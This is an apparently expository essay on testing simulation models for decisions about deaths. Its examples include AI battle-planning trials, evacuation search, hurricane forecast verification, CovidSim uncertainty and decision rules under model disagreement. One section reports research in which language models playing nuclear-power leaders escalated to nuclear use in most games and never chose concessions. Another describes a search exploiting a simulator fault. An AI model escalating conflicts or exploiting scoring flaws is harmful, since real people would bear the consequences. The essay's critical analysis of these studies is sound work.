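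In DASH-2, the task was to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute, but not all of their plans would have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He did not say how many plans failed. The software teams had only two weeks to build the tools.

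DASH-3 was held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans there were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. People took about 19 minutes, and the AI systems took less than one.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The trial used a simulated combat scenario, and staff added bad weather by hand, but the published percentages are the judges' ratings of the plans. Neither article reports that anyone ran the finished plans through a simulation to see whether they succeeded or how many people died. A plan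 rated viable could still turn out badly, so the trial gives no evidence about whether the tools' plans would lead to more or fewer deaths.

The comparison also favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents. People forgot this material under pressure, while the best tools retained it. The company behind the 97% result had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. That result was also the best score among the seven teams that brought tools, while the 48% covers the human plans in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the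 average tool with the average team.

The result still has some value despite these caveats, because real battles also involve stress and unfamiliar problems, and a tool that works under both conditions would be useful. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Thunderforge, the Pentagon's war-planning project, is supposed to go further, with AI agents that test plans in simulated war games and refine them. This would supply the scoring that the published DASH results lack. But it is a supplier's claim about a product in development, and one partial trial in a tabletop exercise is weak evidence for it. If the agents work as promised, commanders will face a new problem, because a program that refines plans against a simulation will tend to overrate the plans it recommends.

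### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the invented county uses an automated search to score 100 evacuation plans. Unknown to the analysts, every plan would result in exactly 20 deaths. The program estimates each plan's expected deaths from a limited number of runs, with a standard error of 4, so some plans look better than they are and others look worse.

The search then recommends the plan with the lowest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the lowest of 100 estimates will on average be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value:

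20 − 2.5 × 4 = 10 deaths.

The county expects 10 deaths and gets 20, although no single estimate was biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper. It gets worse as more plans are compared. The best of 10 such plans would appear to result in about 14 deaths, and the best of 1,000 in about 7.

If every new plan would really lead to 20 deaths, picking the one with the lowest estimate causes no extra deaths, only a worse result than predicted. The choice becomes dangerous when the county compares that plan with one it has studied more carefully. Suppose thousands of runs support the estimate of 16 deaths for the earlier plan, which moves only the people in the flood zone. If officials replace it with the new plan because the new plan's estimate is 10, four more people will die on average.

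Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what the analysts would have expected before seeing it. In a simple version, every plan starts with the same expected value:

corrected estimate = m + w × (raw estimate − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average for all the plans, σ is the standard error of an estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values. In the example the plans are identical, so τ and w are both 0, the corrected estimate is 20, and the county keeps its flood-zone plan.

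The analysts don't know τ, but they can estimate it. The variance of the 100 raw estimates should be about τ² + σ². If the estimates have a standard deviation of 4, the same as the standard error, chance alone can explain all the differences between them. If they have a standard deviation of 5, then τ = √(25 − 16) = 3 and w = 9/25 = 0.36. The best plan would then appear to cost about 7.5 lives, and the correction gives

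20 + 0.36 × (7.5 − 20) = 15.5.

The new plan is now better than the flood-zone plan by half a life, rather than the eight or nine lives shown in the raw numbers.

The correction can also change the ranking. With the same m and τ, suppose one plan has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 6, and another has 14 with a standard error of 2. The corrected figures are 18.4 and 15.8, so the second plan is the better choice. Its estimate moved less because it was based on more evidence.

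A simpler safeguard is to test the winning plan again on storms not used in the search. In the first example, its new score would be about 20. Testing every plan against the same storms also helps, as it did with two options. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all the plans, the part that differs between them has a standard deviation of 2, and the best plan appears to result in 15 deaths instead of 10.

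Retesting the chosen plan on newly simulated storms removes only the part of the overestimate that comes from sampling error. If the simulator is biased towards that plan, the new results will have the same bias.

### When a search exploits a fault in the simulator

Suppose the modeller in the invented county forgot to enter the capacity of one bridge, and the program treats the blank as "no limit". The original plans send few cars over that bridge, so the mistake hardly affects their scores. A search that tries 10,000 routes will soon find plans that send half the county across it. The simulated cars never queue there, so everyone who crosses it gets out in time, and the best plan scores 6 deaths. On the real bridge, thousands of people would be stuck in traffic when the water arrived.

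A good route and a missing number both lower the score, so the search treats both the same way. An automated search therefore needs a more accurate simulator than a comparison of two human-made plans does. Human planners tend to avoid absurd plans, so many of the simulator's mistakes never affect the comparison.

Analysts should be suspicious of a plan that scores far better than anything an experienced planner has proposed, particularly if nobody can explain the improvement. They can trace the improvement through the model, and if nearly all of it comes from one road, one shelter or one assumption about behaviour, they should check that item against the real world. They can also change the item slightly and see how the score responds. A sound plan should score a little worse when a bridge carries 10% fewer cars, but a plan that depends on a missing capacity limit will fail as soon as someone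 enters any realistic one. Other warning signs are settings at the very edge of the permitted range and a good score that disappears in a simulator built by a different team.

Reading individual runs can reveal problems that averages hide. Holland and colleagues examined hundreds of encounters by hand, and the ten reversals in 21 seconds came from one of them. This happened because the engineers had set the penalty for reversals too low in the first version of ACAS X, which made it reverse too freely.

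War games may be especially vulnerable. If AI agents play the enemy, a program that refines plans against them may settle on a plan that depends on the simulated enemy always protecting its headquarters first, or never attacking at night. A real opponent may not have that habit, and an enemy's behaviour is harder to check before the fighting starts than the measurements of a bridge.

Analysts can also search for cases where the recommended option fails. Lee and colleagues had a program look for the most likely ways for ACAS X to fail. It started from 100 simulated encounters that were already likely to go wrong and found a near-collision in 18 of them. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The county could likewise search for plausible storms in which the recommended plan does much worse than the flood-zone plan. Finding none would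 be some reassurance, but the search can't find failures the simulator can't represent, such as a traffic jam on a bridge modeled with unlimited capacity.

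## Testing whether the simulated deaths can be believed

Finding the missing bridge capacity in the invented county requires comparing the simulation with a calculation whose answer is known, or with traffic on a real road. Extra runs would not reveal it. Modellers have four main tests, and it makes sense to check the code first, then how well the simulation matches past events, then the stated probabilities, and finally which inputs the answer depends on.

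### What each test can show

*Verification* checks that a program computes what its designers meant it to compute. The usual method is to give it a problem with a known answer. If 1,000 cars have to cross a bridge that carries 500 an hour, the last car should get across after two hours, so a program that clears the queue in ten minutes has a fault. Analysts can also halve the simulation's time step. If the number of deaths changes much, it depends partly on how the program divides up time and not only on the storm. Both checks could fail to catch the missing capacity, because the error was in the data file rather than the code, so someone also has to check the inputs for the decision at hand. Even with correct inputs and no bugs, a program can still model hurricanes incorrectly.

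*Validation* compares the model's output with real events that the modellers did not use to build it. Suppose the county's analysts adjusted the share of households that obey an evacuation order until the model reproduced the traffic jams of one past evacuation. The match proves very little, because they adjusted the model to produce it. They need to test the model on a second evacuation.

Validation also applies only to a particular use. The lung simulations predicted the right direction of change for waiting-list deaths but the wrong direction for the transplant rate, so accuracy on one output is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

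A model has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as it predicts. If it gave each of 50 past storms a 20% chance of hitting the county, about ten should have hit. If only four did, the county would have good reason to think 20% was too high, because a true chance of 20% would produce four or fewer hits less than 2% of the time. But one county might have only ten such storms on record. If none of them hit, a true chance of 20% would produce that result 11% of the time, and a true chance of 8% would produce it 43% of the time. The county couldn't rule out either, even though it should evacuate at 20% and wait at 8%. Forecasters reduce this problem by pooling storms from many places.

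Good calibration alone isn't enough. If one in twenty of the storms that come this close hits the county, a program that always gave a 5% chance of a hit would be perfectly calibrated but would never recommend an evacuation.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the answer changes when the inputs do. In the invented evacuation, the number of lives saved by leaving now is

p × (w − 40) − c,

where p is the chance of a hit, w is the deaths if the county waits and the storm hits, and c is the deaths that the evacuation itself causes. The original figures were 20%, 150 and 12, which gave ten lives. Suppose the analysts are unsure of all three and think p could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, w from 120 to 180, and c from 6 to 18, with every value in each range equally likely.

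A common measure is the *Sobol index*, which is the share of the output's variance that one input causes on its own:

S = (variance caused by that input alone) / (total variance).

Here the total variance is about 65. The chance of a hit accounts for 40 of that, so its index is 0.62. Each of the other two inputs accounts for 12, an index of 0.18, and the last 2% or so comes from p and w varying together. The chance of a hit is also the only input that can reverse the recommendation alone. If it is 10%, evacuating leads to one more death than waiting, while the worst value of either other input still gives evacuation four fewer deaths than waiting. The county should therefore spend its remaining hours improving the forecast rather than the estimate of road deaths.

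The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on the input ranges that someone chose. The analysis also cannot vary anything the model leaves out, so if the model has no hospitals, the Sobol indices cannot show whether hospitals matter.

### Hurricanes, where forecasters get a score every season

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and peak wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with the "best track", its careful reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. Its *Forecast Verification* page provides the individual errors of its Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so outsiders can check the results.

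The official scores for 2025 come from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). The DeepMind row shows the error for the average track of Google DeepMind's AI ensemble. The European and American models are conventional.

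| Atlantic track error, 2025 | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31 | 49 | 81 | 169 |
| DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 173 |
| European model (ECMWF) | 38 | 65 | 103 | 175 |
| American model (GFS) | 46 | 79 | 129 | 362 |
| No-skill baseline | 89 | 191 | 294 | 429 |

The baseline is a simple formula that uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms but knows nothing about today's atmosphere. It is there because a small error could just mean an easy season. Forecasters define *skill* as the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

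skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

Two days ahead, that gives 78% for DeepMind, 74% for the official forecast, 66% for the European model and 59% for the American one.

The comparison is fair in two ways that matter for any test of this kind. The Center scores every model on the same set of forecasts, and it scores only what forecasters could have had in time. A new run of the American model finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the Center scores the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

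These results largely settle the earlier disagreement about whether any single model beats the official forecast. In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at every range up to four days. Its advantage was larger in the eastern Pacific, where its average error five days ahead was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast. The two forecasts weren't independent, though, because 2025 was the first season in which the Center's forecasters used AI models in their live work.

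The 135 forecasts in the two-day column are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from at most 11 named storms, since DeepMind's output was missing for the first two of the season, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. One storm can also change an average considerably. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* quotes a meteorologist who put the American model's average five-day error for Hurricane Melissa at more than 500 miles, because it kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened. A NOAA presentation puts the official five-day error for the same storm at about half the recent average.

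The forecasts ranked differently on peak wind. Two days ahead, the European model's average wind error was 24 knots, slightly worse than the no-skill baseline of 23. DeepMind's error was 12 knots and the official forecast's was 13. A county that chose the European model for its respectable track forecasts would therefore have got wind forecasts with no skill, and hurricane deaths depend on both track and wind.

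Forecast accuracy also varies by season. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024. In 2025 they set no records, but their errors were still below the five-year average. Official wind forecast errors in 2025 were well above their five-year average, by 37% two days ahead, in a year when an unusually large share of forecasts involved storms that strengthened very fast.

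Only unofficial scores are available for 2026 so far, because the Center publishes its verification after the season ends. Local 10 reported scores from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, covering the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts were ahead in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, which makes it less likely that its 2025 results were luck.

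The Center's forecasters also state probabilities, so we can test their calibration. For each patch of disturbed weather, they give the chance that it will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Storms formed at roughly the rate stated in the two-day forecasts, but more often than seven-day forecasts of 10% to 30% implied. When forecasts are too low, an official who waits for the chance to pass some threshold would tend to act late.

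The National Hurricane Center builds its forecast cone from circles around the storm's predicted positions, each sized so that two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circle for two days ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles. If future errors are similar, the storm's centre will be outside that circle one time in three, so a county just beyond the edge of the cone isn't safe.

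These scores cover only the weather. The invented county's analysts would have to test their simulated households and roads separately, for example by comparing simulated traffic with traffic counts from a past evacuation.

### Epidemics, and the model behind Report 9

Epidemic modellers can rarely test their projections cleanly, because ministers act on them and so prevent the outcomes they describe. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which compared ways of slowing the coronavirus. Its best-known figure was about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything. A week later Britain was in lockdown, so nobody can check that figure against events. Nor can anyone check the British Covid inquiry's later figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths, because it also depends on events that did not happen.

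The report's numbers are easier to test. They came from CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how far the program's death counts could be trusted.

They first tried to reproduce the published results with the original code. They got exactly the same numbers, but only on one cloud computing service, and their attempts on a Linux machine failed. An exact match is good evidence that the published numbers came from this code, but little evidence that the code is correct, since rerunning a program with a bug produces the same wrong numbers.

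The main study was a sensitivity analysis. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, far too many to vary together, and some, such as those for vaccination, were not used to simulate Covid at that time. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues tested 60 in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that mattered. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, then ran the model up to 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

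In both scenarios, the government isolated suspected cases and quarantined their households. When weekly admissions to intensive care passed an upper threshold, it also closed schools and universities and imposed social distancing. It lifted these two measures when admissions fell below a lower threshold. The first scenario used thresholds of 60 and 15 admissions and assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody were immune. The second, which was deadlier, used thresholds of 400 and 300 and assumed that each would infect 2.6 others.

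For the first scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and they showed a small chance of around 45,000 to 50,000 deaths, five or six times the published figure. Report 9's figure was roughly at the lower edge of the middle 68% of results.

Edeling and colleagues also calculated how much the model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. They divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its average to compare inputs and outputs on one scale. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the 19 inputs. For the predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, so the model amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second. A minister who saw only one number could not have known this. In the second scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with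 other plausible inputs reached that total in under 200.

The model did worse when compared with real deaths. Neither scenario's range captured the British death count well, and the first scenario predicted far too few deaths. The simulated epidemic also started too slowly in both. Uncertainty in the 19 inputs can't fully explain these errors, because the inputs had already been varied across their whole ranges.

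Part of the mismatch may come from a difference in policy rather than an error in the model. The scenarios switched measures on and off at fixed thresholds, and Britain followed a different policy. Edeling and colleagues also point out that the Imperial team never claimed their settings would match the deaths of the coming months. A fair validation would rerun the model with the measures Britain adopted, on the dates it adopted them. If the modellers then adjust other settings until the curve fits, they are again matching events they have already used.

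A close fit to the recorded deaths may be weak evidence for a simulation's forecasts. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four uncertain assumptions in an epidemic model. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but very different numbers of people who had been infected or were immune. Immunity affects what happens after a government lifts restrictions. If one model has half the population immune and another a tenth, they can give opposite advice about next month even though they agree on the deaths so far.

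Three of the 19 inputs explained about half of the variance in CovidSim's simulated deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two were how far distancing reduced contacts and how long it took to isolate a case, both of which depend on what people and officials do. Behaviour also has large effects in much simpler models. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021), simulated people changed their behaviour slightly in response to the epidemic, and the peak came up to 50% later.

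Report 9 is still useful for its main practical message, that Britain would need several measures at once. Even in the tail of the first scenario, deaths reach only about a tenth of the 510,000 the report projected for doing nothing. Edeling and colleagues did not test the do-nothing scenario, and that figure is probably too high because it ignores voluntary caution. But the gap is so wide that both numbers could be badly wrong without changing which is larger. The model gives much weaker support for choosing between two sets of restrictions that differ by a few thousand deaths, unless its errors shift both totals in the same direction by about the same amount.

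### War games between language models

Simulations of war are harder still to test, because no one can rerun a war and there has never been a nuclear exchange to compare a model with. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all, including one game for each model against a copy of itself.

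On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each option had a number that the models could not see, such as 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration and 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action higher than the model had chosen.

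Press accounts differ on what Payne's 95% figure means, and the paper uses it in two ways. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides signalled nuclear action, without necessarily firing anything. In another, it is the share that "saw tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as a move of 450 or higher. Both can be true, since each would describe 20 of the 21 games.

Under the second meaning, a game could count as nuclear "use" even if nobody fired a weapon, because two of the options above 450 are threats. At 850 a leader targets cities and demands surrender, and at 950 a leader prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne reports three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat before either side had crossed the 450 line, though weapons may have been used later in those games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it once,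 and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

The models' restraint depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The rules of the game also pushed the models toward escalation, so the results don't by themselves show that language models are dangerously warlike. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won. In one scenario the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that they had to consider "all options". Payne replies to a similar objection by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same framing. He has a point, because GPT-5.2 played a copy of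 itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The character of the model therefore matters, but we still can't tell how much of the 95% comes from the models and how much from the rules.

League and Dawson (War on the Rocks, September 2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, without set goals or a list of moves to choose from. The two sides avoided war, even when Red got new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

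This fits the idea that the objective drives the escalation, but the evidence is slim because each version was run only a few times. If such games ended in nuclear war half the time, three peaceful runs in a row would still turn up once in eight tries. League and Dawson admit that they can't distinguish their explanation from the rival one, that the models learned aggressive habits from their training text. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the goals and the menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

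A cleaner experiment would change one of these at a time, over hundreds of games. It would show what drives the models' choices, but not whether real leaders would make the same ones. The nearest available check is to compare the models with people playing the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Even a close match would be indirect evidence, because experts in a simulation may not act as presidents would in a real crisis.

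For now, a commander could reasonably use such games to find ways a plan might go wrong. Multiplying deaths by the share of games that ended in nuclear war would be a mistake, because nothing connects that share to the probability of a real nuclear war.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

Payne's three models came from three companies, and all of them escalated readily. But they had all learned from large bodies of human writing, including Cold War strategy, and played under the same scoring rule. A fault in either would affect all three, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

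Suppose two models each give the right advice on a choice between two options 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If both models rely on the same faulty data and always fail together, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time, the same as one model alone.

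Most real cases fall between these extremes. If every pair of models has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging n equally accurate models reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten models provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide about as much as just under two. An analyst who reports that ten models agree should therefore also say what the models have in common, such as a death rate taken from the same early study.

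Hurricane forecasters have long combined models built by different agencies, which are less likely to share mistakes. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, over the three seasons to 2025, the best individual model in their Atlantic track comparison, the European one, had about 5% less skill than the leading combinations at most forecast ranges. DeepMind's model was too new to be included. Yearly scoring against real storms showed that the combinations worked, but epidemic and war modellers can seldom test their models this way.

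### How much proof a decision needs

No model passes every test perfectly, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough. ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices, gives a procedure for this. Its central rule is that the proof required rises with the harm that a wrong answer could do. The invented county could apply it like this:

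1. **State the question.** Should the county order everyone out now, or wait?
2. **State what the model is for.** It will estimate deaths under both options, for a storm of this strength, on the roads as they are this year. Evidence from a weaker storm or an older road network counts for less.
3. **Rate the risk of relying on it.** This combines two things: how much the model will influence the decision compared with other evidence, and how bad a wrong decision would be. If officials have nothing else to go on and dozens of lives are at stake, both are high.
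4. **Set the targets before testing.** The standard lists 13 factors to consider, such as the quality of the code, mistakes by the person running it, the accuracy of the inputs, and how closely the validation resembles the real use. The higher the risk, the more demanding the target for each.
5. **Run the tests** and compare the results with the targets.
6. **Decide whether the evidence is good enough**, and record the reasons.

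Setting the targets first matters because people who have already seen the results, and need an answer by noon, will be tempted to call them adequate. For the four tests in this section, the targets might look like this for a low-risk use and a high-risk one:

| Test | Choosing where to hold a practice drill | Deciding whether to evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The modeller tries a few problems with known answers | A separate team tests the code and checks the input files |
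| Validation | Local police find the simulated traffic plausible | The model reproduces two past evacuations that its builders did not use |
| Calibration | None | Analysts check the stated chances of a hit against several seasons of storms |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the two or three most doubtful inputs | Vary every input that could reverse the advice, and try a model with different assumptions |

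These targets are invented. The standard leaves the pass marks to the people who use it, so a careless organisation can set easy ones and still claim to have followed the procedure. The standard was also developed around models of physical processes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices takes the same approach but excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. The steps still make sense for an AI weather model or a war game, but the modellers would have to devise their own suitable tests.

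A harder problem is that the rule requires the most evidence where the least is usually available. A model of a nuclear crisis needs stronger evidence than a storm model but has far less, because small storms are much more common than nuclear wars. Under the standard, a model that misses its targets must have less influence or a narrower job. Its builders can also improve it or gather more evidence, but they don't have time to do either in the two days before a hurricane arrives.

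The county's storm forecasts might meet their targets even if no one had tested its traffic model against a real evacuation. Officials could then rely on the forecasts for the 20% chance of a hit and use records of past evacuations to estimate road deaths, giving a wide range.

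## Comparing expected deaths when probabilities and models are uncertain

Suppose the invented county's models pass their tests, and the estimates of 20 expected deaths for evacuating and 30 for waiting are sound. Officials still need a reason to choose the option with fewer expected deaths, and a way to choose when another model with an equally good record gives a lower estimate for waiting.

### The case for the fewest expected deaths

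The usual rule is to choose the option a with the lowest value of

E(a) = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ(a),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and dᵢ(a) is the number of people who die if officials choose a and outcome i follows. This is a special case of the Bayes criterion, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies to outcomes of any kind, good or bad. The expected-deaths version assumes that only deaths matter and that every death is equally bad.

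One argument for the rule starts from individual risk. Expected deaths equal the sum of each person's chance of dying, even if a single event would kill many people together. If the county has 100,000 people, their average risk is 1 in 5,000 if they evacuate and about 1 in 3,300 if they wait. Someone who had no idea whether she would be in a flooded house or in an ambulance on a crowded road would have good reason to want the evacuation. But the average can fall while some people's risk rises, and adding up deaths can't show whether that is fair.

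The other argument is about repeated decisions. In a single storm of this kind, evacuating leads to more deaths than waiting 80% of the time. Over ten such storms, a county that always evacuates has a 62% chance of fewer total deaths than one that always waits. Over 100 storms, that chance is more than 99%, and always evacuating saves an average of 1,000 lives in total. A national agency that advises many counties is in roughly this position, and so is a committee whose rules will rank thousands of lung patients.

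Repetition helps only if the errors differ from one decision to the next. If the real chance of a hit is 8% in all 100 storms, and the same faulty model gives 20% each time, always evacuating leads to about 320 more deaths than always waiting.

The argument from many decisions also weakens when a choice can't be repeated. A president in a nuclear crisis won't face 99 more like it, so good and bad luck have no chance to even out. A government that follows the rule in many one-off decisions, about floods, epidemics and wars, will probably save lives overall if the decisions are of roughly similar size. But if one of them could kill more people than all the others put together, its outcome decides the total. For such a choice, only the argument from individual risk still supports the rule.

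### Life-years and catastrophes

A death count gives equal weight to the death of a child and the death of a patient with a month to live. The alternative is to count *life-years lost*, the years each person would otherwise have lived.

In the invented county, suppose the 12 people who die in the evacuation are mostly from young families killed in road crashes, and would have lived another 40 years on average. Those who die in the storm are mostly elderly and would have lived another 10. Evacuating then loses 12 × 40 + 8 × 10 = 560 expected life-years, and waiting loses 30 × 10 = 300. The recommendation changes from evacuating to waiting, although the expected deaths under each option are the same. If the evacuation mainly killed frail hospital patients and the storm mainly killed people in middle age, counting life-years would strengthen the case for evacuating.

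To count life-years as well as deaths, analysts have to estimate how long each victim would have lived. This is hardest for frail patients, and giving them an ordinary life expectancy for their age would overstate the years lost in an evacuation. Analysts can report both totals, and if the totals favour different options, officials need to know before they choose.

The expected-deaths rule also ignores whether many deaths would happen at once. Suppose one flood plan is certain to kill 20 people, while another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 and otherwise kills nobody. The expected deaths are 20 and 10, so the rule favours the second plan. Many people would choose the first because they are *averse to catastrophe*, which means they would accept more deaths on average to avoid a small chance of a very large number.

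Jeffrey has a similar example about money. Someone who thinks a statement is four times as likely to be true as false should gladly bet one dollar on it at even odds. The same person may sensibly refuse to bet $1,000, because losing $1,000 can be more than a thousand times as bad as losing one. To treat deaths in this way, an analyst can raise each death count to a power k greater than 1 before averaging:

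score = Σ pᵢ × dᵢᵏ, where the lowest score is best.

With k = 1.2, the certain loss of 20 lives scores 36 and the risky plan scores 40, so the certain loss is now the better option. With k = 1.1, the scores are 27 and 20, so the risky plan is again better. In the evacuation example, setting k at 1.2 means the county should evacuate once the chance of a hit reaches about 6.3%, instead of 10.9%.

The best reason for this aversion is that a disaster can destroy what people need to recover from it. If 1,000 people die at once in a small town, its hospital may close and more people may die later. But an analyst could add those later deaths to the count directly, which would be clearer than hiding them in an exponent. The remaining reasons, such as public horror at mass death, are much harder to defend to the families of the ten extra people who die on average, because it makes no difference to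 them whether 999 others would have died at the same moment.

Regulators sometimes use a limit on the chance of disaster instead. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg describe one in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, which draws on their work with scientists at a large insurance company. The British regulator requires insurers to run their business so that they go bust at most once in 200 years. Usable records of how often hurricanes strike cover at most 120 years, so even a clear limit can depend on events no one has had time to observe.

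### When two models rank the options differently

Suppose a second model gives the storm a 10% chance of hitting the invented county, and the deaths in each outcome stay the same. Evacuating now leads to 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 16 expected deaths and waiting leads to 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the ranking reverses. The break-even chance is still 10.9%, which is below the first model's forecast and above the second's.

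Officials could apply any of three common rules:

- **Averaging** takes the mean of the models' expected deaths and picks the option with the lower mean.
- **The worst-case rule** looks at each option's highest expected deaths under any model and picks the option for which that figure is lowest. Decision theorists call it *minimax* or *maxmin*, depending on whether they count losses or gains.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the best available one under the same model. The difference is the option's *regret*, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

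| Invented example | 20% model | 10% model | Equal-weight average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Wait | 30 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 | 10 |

All three rules favour evacuating. Evacuating leads to one more expected death than waiting if the 10% model is right, but ten fewer if the 20% model is right. The county should therefore wait only if it is more than ten times as confident in the 10% model as in the 20% model. Because the two differences are so unequal, officials can make the decision without establishing which model is better.

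The rules can easily disagree in other cases, and each can mislead.

Averaging assumes that the weights are fair. Equal weights make sense if the models are equally credible and don't share the same sources, but including a near-copy of a model counts nearly the same estimate twice without adding information. If the county collected 11 versions of the 10% model and one of the 20% model, an equally weighted average would favour waiting.

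Weighting models by past performance is better in principle, but hard to justify when large storms are rare. According to Roussos and colleagues, the standard American record contains only about 300 hurricanes, a third of them major. The weights also depend on the scoring method. The Australian weather bureau listed more than 50 methods for judging probability forecasts, and different methods can favour different models.

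An average can also combine theories that can't both be true. Roussos and colleagues describe 13 models that the risk-modelling company RMS used to estimate how often hurricanes would reach the American coast. Some are based on the theory that the Atlantic switches between active and quiet periods and may become quiet again. Others are based on the theory that pollution and volcanic particles cooled the sea and made the 1970s and 1980s quiet, so they include no such switch and predict more hurricanes. Someone who sees only the average can't tell that scientists disagree, because averaging 14% and 16% gives the same result as averaging 0% and 30%.

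The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it assumes that every model on the list is worth taking seriously. Suppose the county adds a crude third model that also gives a 20% chance of a hit but predicts 60 deaths on the roads instead of 12. The worst case for evacuating rises to 60 + 8 = 68 deaths, while the worst case for waiting stays at 30. The rule now favours waiting because of the third model, even if everybody thinks that model is almost certainly wrong.

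Jeffrey calls the worst-case rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". It amounts to assuming that nature is a malicious opponent who picks the probabilities that will hurt us most. He concedes that this much caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when it is.

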